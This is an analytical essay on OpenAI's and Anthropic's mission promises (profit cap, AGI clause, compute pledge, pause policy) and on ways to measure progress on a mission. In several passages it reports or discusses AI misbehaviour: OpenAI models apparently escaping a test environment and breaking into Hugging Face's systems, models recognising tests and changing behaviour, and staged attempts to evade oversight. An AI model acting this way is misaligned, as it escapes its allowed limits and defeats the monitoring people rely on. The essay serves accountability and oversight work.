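Altman's return to OpenAI doesn't show whether money or the mission steered the company, because either could explain it. A great deal of money was at stake, but both sides could also appeal to the mission. One former director said that the aim of the firing was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", while those who wanted Altman back could argue that a company that had lost its staff couldn't achieve much either.

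Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms slightly supports the view that vagueness causes drift, because its restrictions were specific and survived despite large possible losses. But it is unknown how much employees and investors expected to lose, and the founders may have had enough control to ignore them.

The GPT-4o update also fits the superstakeholder theory poorly. The testers who objected to HH presumably had shares, like many of their colleagues, and choosing a different version would hardly have changed the value of those shares. People with similar financial interests disagreed, and the side with metrics to support it won. But OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy, so the case suggests that it lacked a way to measure sycophancy rather than a clearer purpose.

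A stock market listing could be a better test. If employees who have sold most of their shares become more willing to delay a risky product than colleagues who still hold theirs, owning shares probably contributes to the reluctance to delay. Researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they sold, because those who sell early may already have been more cautious or less committed.

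The opposite test would change a rule without changing anyone's shares. OpenAI came close to this in May 2025, when it promised to block launches over problems such as deception and poor reliability, even if A/B tests looked good. A record of the launches it considered afterwards, including any it stopped, would show whether the rule affected its decisions.

The chapter's remedies depend partly on a clear mission. One is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over about three years. Somebody has to choose and measure those goals, and harm from a powerful future system might appear long after the shares are paid out. Another is to borrow cheaply on the condition that lenders receive shares if the founders abandon the mission. A lender could hardly enforce that condition if nobody can say what would count as abandoning a mission to "benefit all of humanity".

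### Revenue as a means to the mission

Neither explanation fits OpenAI's first commercial step well. The nonprofit had no shareholders, not even among its staff. According to the chapter, the founders added for-profit subsidiaries because they decided they could not compete without much more capital. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for moving to a more conventional for-profit structure, arguing that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI.

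AI developers argue that a company can influence how advanced AI turns out only if it builds some of the best models. They say that building these models costs more than donors will give, and that investors will fund only a company that is likely to earn a great deal. On this view, a developer needs revenue to pursue its mission, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it prefers.

Ordinary philanthropy certainly could not cover AI developers' costs. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic was not short of cash, since it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but that would cover less than a third of the leases.

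The first step of the argument is the weakest. A developer that tests other companies' models, or publishes safety research on smaller ones, might also do some good for much less money. Defenders of the argument reply that companies with the best models set the standards others follow, and that if a careful developer drops out, only careless ones will be left. This may be true, but every developer can say it about its rivals, and the race speeds up if they all do.

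Even if all three steps hold, they justify only as much revenue as a developer needs to stay competitive, and they don't establish how much that is. Compartamos defended its high interest rates in a similar way, but the defence became harder to assess once the rates also enriched shareholders. OpenAI's target of 5 percent more daily users is hard to assess for the same reason, because it may have helped pay for safety research and would certainly have pleased investors.

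A developer could make its claim easier to check by making commitments before the revenue arrives. It could publish the share of its computing power it will devote to safety work as sales grow, or name products it will not sell at any price. Anthropic's two military restrictions were a commitment of the second kind, and the Pentagon's demand tested them.

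## Have AI developers' precise promises held better than their vague ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises that name a number, a threshold or a deadline, and most of the famous ones did not last. If vague wording causes drift, such promises should last longer than a mission to "benefit all of humanity".

### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI (2019) set up its for-profit arm, it limited how much investors and employees could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected these to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

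OpenAI told investors in writing that its Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. It also allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts. These rules restrained the investors, but they did not stop OpenAI from replacing the structure. OpenAI had warned when it announced the cap on returns that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

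OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation to raise more capital. Opponents petitioned California's attorney general, and OpenAI (2025) replied that it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the plan go ahead on 20 conditions.

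The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, in place of the profits above the cap. It also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a member of the same coalition.

Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose that the investors' caps added up to $100 billion and that nobody else had a claim. If OpenAI paid out $80 billion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps but about $21 billion from a 26 percent stake. If the total were $1 trillion, it would get $900 billion under the caps but only $260 billion from the stake. The nonprofit does better with the stake only if total payouts stay below about $135 billion.

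The cap lasted six years, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was firmly committed to it, because the cap cost investors little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily rich.

### When AGI meant $100 billion

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also used the investors' caps. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when it had.

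Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. They described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

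This definition of AGI is the clearest example of a commercial number replacing a concept from a mission statement, and the number is a poor proxy. A chatbot could qualify as AGI by selling enough advertising, but an AI scientist that cured diseases might never qualify if all the people it cured were too poor to pay.

The companies wanted a number because a contract needs a test that a court can apply, and a court would struggle to decide whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work. They chose the sum due to the early investors, which meant Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. They could have used a test of ability instead, such as performance in a fixed list of occupations, so this choice looks more like the result of bargaining over money than of a vague mission. It isn't evidence of surrogation either, since nothing suggests that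 OpenAI's researchers came to think of AGI as a sum of money.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not include a definition for the panel to apply, and in February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed. The definition mattered less by then because Microsoft had secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. However, OpenAI would still share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

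In April 2026 the companies removed that link too. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the same interpretation. Under the published terms, no right or payment now depends on AGI.

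### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised this work 20 percent of "the compute [processing power] we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never came close to receiving 20 percent. They said it got far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more.

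The pledge was less precise than it looked. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge could have meant giving the team 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the last year. One of Kahn's sources listed these possibilities and said the team never learned which was right. If the last reading was correct, nobody could have proved a breach before 2027.

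OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later said it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the whole company and was still keeping it. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which promised the computing power to the new team's effort.

Outsiders had no way to check the allocation, and staff who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would remove it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained publicly when he resigned that it had struggled for computing power.

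The other leader was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after Altman returned, while another said they had been there from the start. According to the sources, only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over the team's computing power. He never came back to work, so the promised number gave the team little protection.

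### Stopping to help a rival

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but the Charter gave a typical trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles*). In 2019 OpenAI added that it would merge with such a project even if OpenAI's investors got less money or none.

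The trigger contains a probability and a deadline, but OpenAI did not say who would estimate the probability or what makes a rival "value-aligned". If one forecaster put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 40 percent and another put it at 60 percent, OpenAI could accept the lower estimate and keep competing.

OpenAI may soon have to decide whether its promise to help a rival applies. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A rival a year behind might then have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could argue that the promise covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, or that no rival is careful enough to deserve its help. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now views the promise.

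*Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published in April, does not mention stepping aside for a rival. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wrote that OpenAI must be prepared to change its positions, and promised to be open about when and why it changes its principles.

Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the promise formally remains. A condition of the restructuring requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and the clause was still on its website in September 2026. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the commitment by default. The attorneys general therefore preserved the text, but OpenAI can meet the publication requirement without keeping the promise.

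### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter protections before Anthropic went further if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if protections fell behind.

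Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it at first covered only an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The policy's second version, from 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

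Anthropic did keep the part of the policy that came due first. In May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to the relevant models. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and that it added the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

On 24 February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

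- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
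- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".
- In the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

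The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and Anthropic publicly sets nonbinding safety goals.

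The threshold for automating AI research changed as well. Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic now only recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case for safety at that point.

Many people outside the company saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now think AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also say Anthropic did not correct people who thought the old commitment was firmer than it was. They add that the company could have promised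 minimum staffing or spending for its new safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if it thinks the problem needs collective action.

Even so, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they accept that the old policy gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that must stop when a measurement reaches a certain level has a reason to measure less carefully, which is a drawback of precise promises that critics of vague missions tend to overlook.

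Anthropic thought it might be unable to provide the safeguards it had promised for some levels, and it changed its policy before reaching those levels, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no outsider having to agree. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

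### One more nonprofit director

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions on which OpenAI could restructure. All the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sat on the board of the company it controls, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. The memorandum gave OpenAI one year to ensure that at least one more director served only the nonprofit.

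Ten months later it had not done so, and the two directors it appointed in July 2026 had joined both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone, which met the condition about six weeks before the deadline.

*OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. It also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted good publicity. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The deadline may therefore explain why OpenAI appointed somebody, but not why it chose Christiano or acted in September.

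### Numbers and the people who can enforce them

| Promise | What was precise | What was left open | Outcome | Who could stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | 100 times for first-round investors | OpenAI might update its structure | Removed, October 2025 | Attorneys general, who set conditions instead |
| AGI clause | About $100 billion in profit | When a system has the "ability" to earn it | Dropped, April 2026 | Microsoft, which agreed |
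| Computing power | 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 | How much each year | Never met, according to staff | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Assisting a rival | Better-than-even chance within two years | Which rivals qualify, and who decides | Still published, not yet used | Attorneys general, but only over publication |
| Pause | Capability thresholds | Whether a model has crossed one | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Anthropic's board |
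| New director | One person within a year | Almost nothing | Met | Attorneys general |

Broken promises are easier to detect when the promise is precise, so a count of known failures will make precise promises look worse than vague ones. These results therefore don't show that precise promises are weaker. Kahn's sources could compare the team's computing power with the promised 20 percent, but nobody can compare OpenAI's conduct with "benefits all of humanity" in the same way. The mission sentence has survived since 2018 partly because no event could clearly contradict it.

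The companies revised some precise promises that they alone had the power to change. But Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological weapons and its two restrictions on military use, though it could have abandoned either. It says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, while the military restrictions put much of its government business at risk. So a company will sometimes keep a precise promise that nobody can enforce, even when it could lose business by doing so.

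An outside party helps protect a promise only if it shares the mission's goals. Microsoft could have insisted on the AGI clause but had good reason not to, because the clause threatened its own rights. The attorneys general, who were supposed to protect the nonprofit's purpose, gave up the profit cap, but in return they got a large stake for the nonprofit and kept the Charter in force.

Their 20 conditions also allow a rough comparison, because the company and the authorities are the same and only the wording varies. When Not For Private Gain checked the conditions in September 2026, it found OpenAI compliant with simple ones such as keeping its headquarters in California and publishing the Charter. It suspected breaches of three others, which require OpenAI to give the nonprofit the resources it "reasonably" needs, ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions on safety and security,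 and have a majority of "independent" directors. Each of the three depends on a judgement that OpenAI can dispute. Even the board majority, which can be counted, depends on which directors qualify as independent.

In this comparison, precise promises held better where an authority could enforce them, but critics of OpenAI judged which promises were kept, and the precise conditions were also easy to meet. Appointing one director demands far less of a company than giving up profits or pausing the training of a model. OpenAI could also seek easier terms. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School says it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a stock market listing (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Unlike Anthropic's board, OpenAI would need outside approval for such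 a change.

These six promises by two companies are also a very small, hand-picked sample. Most are well known because people argued about them, and kept promises seldom make the news. The share that failed therefore doesn't show how often AI developers break their promises.

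## How could progress on such a mission be measured?

OpenAI's mission concerns its effects on the world, so the company could appoint every director it promised and give its safety researchers every chip they asked for without making humanity any better off. To track those effects, a developer needs a mission measure, a number meant to show progress on the stated purpose. Charities with equally ambitious purposes have been looking for such measures for decades.

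### Bucks and acres

The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, exists to preserve the diversity of plants and animals by protecting the habitats of rare species. For most of its history it judged its success by the donations it raised and the land it protected, or "bucks and acres". Managers understood how headquarters would judge them, and donors liked the simplicity of these measures. By about 2000 the Conservancy had protected 12 million acres in the United States and was taking in $780 million a year.

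Species kept dying out, however, and some were declining on the Conservancy's own land. It had bought property around Schenob Brook in Massachusetts to protect the last bog turtles there, but several years later their numbers began to fall because activities outside the preserve were affecting the water. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Measuring what matters in nonprofits*, the Conservancy decided in 1996 to drop bucks and acres and spent several years trying alternatives, one of which had 98 metrics.

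In *Mission Impossible?*, Sawhill and Williamson (2001) use the case to show how a nonprofit can measure more than its own activity. The Conservancy settled on measures of capacity (the resources it gathers), activity (what its staff do with them) and impact (progress on the mission). Bucks and acres had already covered capacity and activity, but impact was harder to measure. Measuring all the biodiversity on Earth would have cost an enormous amount, and the Conservancy's own effect would barely have shown in the results. It therefore compared the condition of species on its sites with earlier surveys, and tracked its efforts against the worst threats to each site.

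The Conservancy's mission was fairly clear, yet for decades it used acres as a proxy for progress. This probably affected its strategy too, because counting acres gives a charity a reason to buy another small parcel of land but little reason to worry about pollution upstream.

Other charities found different solutions. Goodwill Industries defined its mission narrowly, as raising people out of poverty through work, so it could count the people it trained and placed in jobs. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation chose nine indicators of the bay's health, such as water clarity, and set ten-year targets for each. Government agencies already collected the figures, so the foundation saved money and did not have to assess its own work.

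The Girl Scouts commissioned a study that found that former members were more successful and responsible citizens than other women, and then treated membership as a sign of the organization's success. But girls who join the Scouts might have done better anyway. An AI developer that compared its users' incomes with those of people who don't use AI would face the same problem.

Ebrahim and Rangan (2014), in *What Impact?*, argue that many organisations would do better to measure their immediate outputs or the results for individuals instead of their long-term impact. They would measure only as far along the chain of cause and effect as they have control. A food bank controls how many meals it hands out and has some influence over whether a family goes hungry that month, but almost none over the national poverty rate.

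An AI developer controls whether its chatbot encourages a delusion, but it only partly controls whether a user's mental health improves and has even less control over a country's wages. That is a good reason not to credit its managers for changes in wages. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can still affect wages, so someone else, such as a statistics office, would have to measure this part of the mission.

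### What developers put in

The simplest measures count the resources a developer devotes to its mission. One example is OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to its superalignment team, and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the figure in 2024. Even an outsider who could see OpenAI's records would have to decide what counts as safety work, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell to customers such as banks.

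Outsiders can verify donations more easily. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has promised to put at least 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and that its founders plan to give away four-fifths of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's home page describes three programmes that support medical research, technical work on AI's risks and benefits, and civil society groups, but it gives no spending total.

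Shares are an awkward measure of public benefit because their value depends on commercial success. If Anthropic's value doubled, so would the value of the 5 percent pledge, even if the increase came from launching a model that needed more testing. The same applies to the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI. Donations also don't measure the effects of the products that funded them. They are better evidence of public benefit once the money has achieved something, such as a treatment that patients can get.

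Spending on outside checks is a similarly limited measure. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI independently. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, less than 0.5% of its annual revenue at the pace of the first nine months of 2026. The sum is small for Anthropic but could be large for a new field, and it is a poor guide to how good the evaluations will be.

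### Grading conduct from outside

Outsiders can also grade what developers do. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose chair, Max Tegmark, wants binding safety standards for all developers. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July edition. They relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also surveyed the companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

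| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ | C | C |

All three companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The overall grade combines the two, so a company could raise it by publishing more documents without improving its weak plans for keeping advanced AI under control.

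The index is also a poor guide to progress over time. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is worth 3. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute gave them 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. All three scores rose, but the institute changed its indicators in between, and a company can improve its score by disclosing something it was already doing.

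High grades for conduct don't guarantee good effects. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, the company they ranked highest, for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the index's evidence-gathering, objects that the red lines cover types of use and not outcomes. A developer can therefore follow its own rules while its product contributes to a disaster.

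Some scorecards are easy to check but measure only openness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a university centre that studies large AI models, gave OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data, although OpenAI had named broad categories such as publicly available information and material from partners.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to get around refusals. Because the index counts both kinds of error, a developer can't get a good score just by making its model refuse everything. Testers can question the models directly, so they depend less on what companies choose to disclose. But the index covers only refusals, which are a small part of what "benefits all of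 humanity" could mean.

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems revealed more about its safeguards than most policy documents do. But a count of incidents, though it might seem more objective than a grade, is hard to interpret. A developer that installs better monitors will discover more incidents, so a rising count can mean either worse behaviour or better detection, and only someone who can see the company's internal records can tell which.

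### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see more. Embedded assessors work inside an AI developer and examine its models, records and procedures, ideally with about the same access as an employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun receiving such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require redactions.

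Anthropic redacted the first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a report meant to reduce danger could otherwise help rivals build powerful models sooner. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree.

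METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and to say whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, which they rarely know when a company reports on itself.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff, decides on requests for more access and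 can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms fall well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

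In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators may also not be fully independent. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company they examine. But Accenture, one of its evaluators, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth even if it owns no part of Anthropic. Developers also want some say over the process. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay can protect users if an assessor has found a way to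 misuse a model, but it also means the public learns about problems later.

### Effects on users and on everyone else

Some measures look for effects on people, because even a perfectly run company could still make a product that does people no good. One of the more developed examples is OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, which presents a set of tools for tracking how students learn with AI over long periods. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted in March 2026 that no long-term study had yet shown how generative AI affects learning.

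OpenAI first ran a shorter trial, randomly assigning more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with either a version of ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary online resources. Students using study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, while the gain in neuroscience was statistically inconclusive, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Random assignment avoids the Girl Scouts' problem. But an exam soon after studying doesn't show what students will remember a year later, or whether they could have learned the material without help. OpenAI also designed this trial of its own product.

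OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* describes how the company tests its models' responses on mental health, and adds its first tests against safety standards for teenagers. Tests of mental health safeguards can show whether a model responds well to a message from someone in distress. They are often mistaken for measures of well-being, but they don't show whether that person felt better a month later or would have called a friend if the chatbot had not been there.

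*Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from Aspen Digital, looks beyond users and proposes new AI benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compete) based on the United Nations' development goals. It found that people polled in 28 countries ranked ending hunger among their highest priorities, but only 3.6 percent of 13,592 projects in a database of AI work on the goals addressed it. About 36 percent addressed industry, innovation and infrastructure.

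Developers already compete on benchmark scores, so a respected test of skills that farmers need might redirect some research. But a benchmark measures what a model can do before anyone uses it. Even a model that diagnosed crop diseases perfectly could fail to feed anyone if farmers have no phones or can't afford the treatment. Counting projects also measures only activity, because one good project might help more people than a hundred others.

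### Breaking "benefits all of humanity" into parts

The measures so far cover only parts of the mission. To cover more of it, a developer could divide "benefits all of humanity" into four parts and choose a measure for each. The division below is only an illustration, and others would divide the mission differently.

| Part | Candidate measure | Data source | Delay | Possible auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
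| Reach | Weekly users per 100 people in richer and poorer countries | Developer's usage records and population figures | Weeks | Accounting firm |
| Harm avoided | Difference in well-being between users with and without a safeguard, chosen at random | Surveys of users | Months | University researchers with the raw data |
| Distribution of gains | Change in real income at different income levels | National household surveys | One to three years or more | Statistics offices |
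| Human control | Share of staged attempts to evade oversight that the developer detects | Tests and internal records | Weeks for the test, perhaps decades for the outcome | Embedded assessors |

Suppose a developer has a billion weekly users, 700 million in richer countries with 2 billion people and 300 million in poorer countries with 6 billion. It reaches 35 of every 100 people in the richer countries and 5 of every 100 in the poorer ones. If it gains another 100 million users in the richer countries, its total rises by 10 percent, which would please investors, but the gap widens to 40 against 5. Counting users by country can therefore reveal a difference between the commercial goal and the mission, using the same records as the total.

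Harm avoided is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The developer could give a new safeguard, such as reminders to take a break, to a random half of a group of users and survey everyone a month later. Suppose 2 percent of people without the reminders report that their mental health has got much worse, compared with 1.8 percent of those with them. Across a billion users, that difference would be 2 million people. The developer would need roughly 73,000 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. That is too many for most universities, but developers already run A/B tests on large numbers of users. The survey would still miss people who stopped answering and anyone harmed by somebody else's use of the product.

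Statistics offices can measure the distribution of income, but they can't easily tell why it changed. If office clerks' real incomes fell by 3 percent over two years, the cause might be AI, a recession or a new tax. Researchers could compare regions that adopted AI early with similar regions that adopted it late, but even a good comparison would seldom separate OpenAI's effect from Google's. This part of the mission is therefore a poor basis for judging one company's managers, although governments need to know what caused the change in incomes.

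Human control is the hardest part of such a mission to measure. If assessors staged 200 attempts by a model to evade oversight and the developer's monitors caught 190, the 95 percent detection rate would apply only to tricks the assessors had thought of, and a more capable model might find others. A year without any known loss of control is no better as evidence, because it could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models were incapable of escaping, or that an attempt went unnoticed.

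Even four accurate measures would not add up to a single score, because the mission doesn't rank its parts.

### When the final number would come too late

A serious objection to measuring missions at all is that the most important outcomes, such as whether an AI system causes a catastrophe, may not be known until it is too late to act on them. A developer could improve on every metric for ten years and then have a single failure that outweighs all the earlier gains.

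Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. This bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, so they may fail more often in real use than the test results suggest.

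People manage other rare disasters without waiting for them to happen. Airlines, for example, inspect their engines and record near misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many AI risks depend as much on a developer's procedures as on the model. Assessors can already check whether monitors cover every place where a company uses a model internally, and how staff respond to a warning. They need to do this well before a launch. Apollo points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

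Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims about safety, which assessors then try to confirm or refute, much as independent auditors do in other high-stakes industries. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
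- If a model reasoned about doing so, somebody could detect it.

Evidence against any of these four claims would be a useful warning long before a disaster. Evidence for them is less conclusive, because all four could hold for today's models and fail for the next ones. The claims also concern deliberate subversion by a model, so they would not cover a catastrophe caused by people misusing an obedient one.

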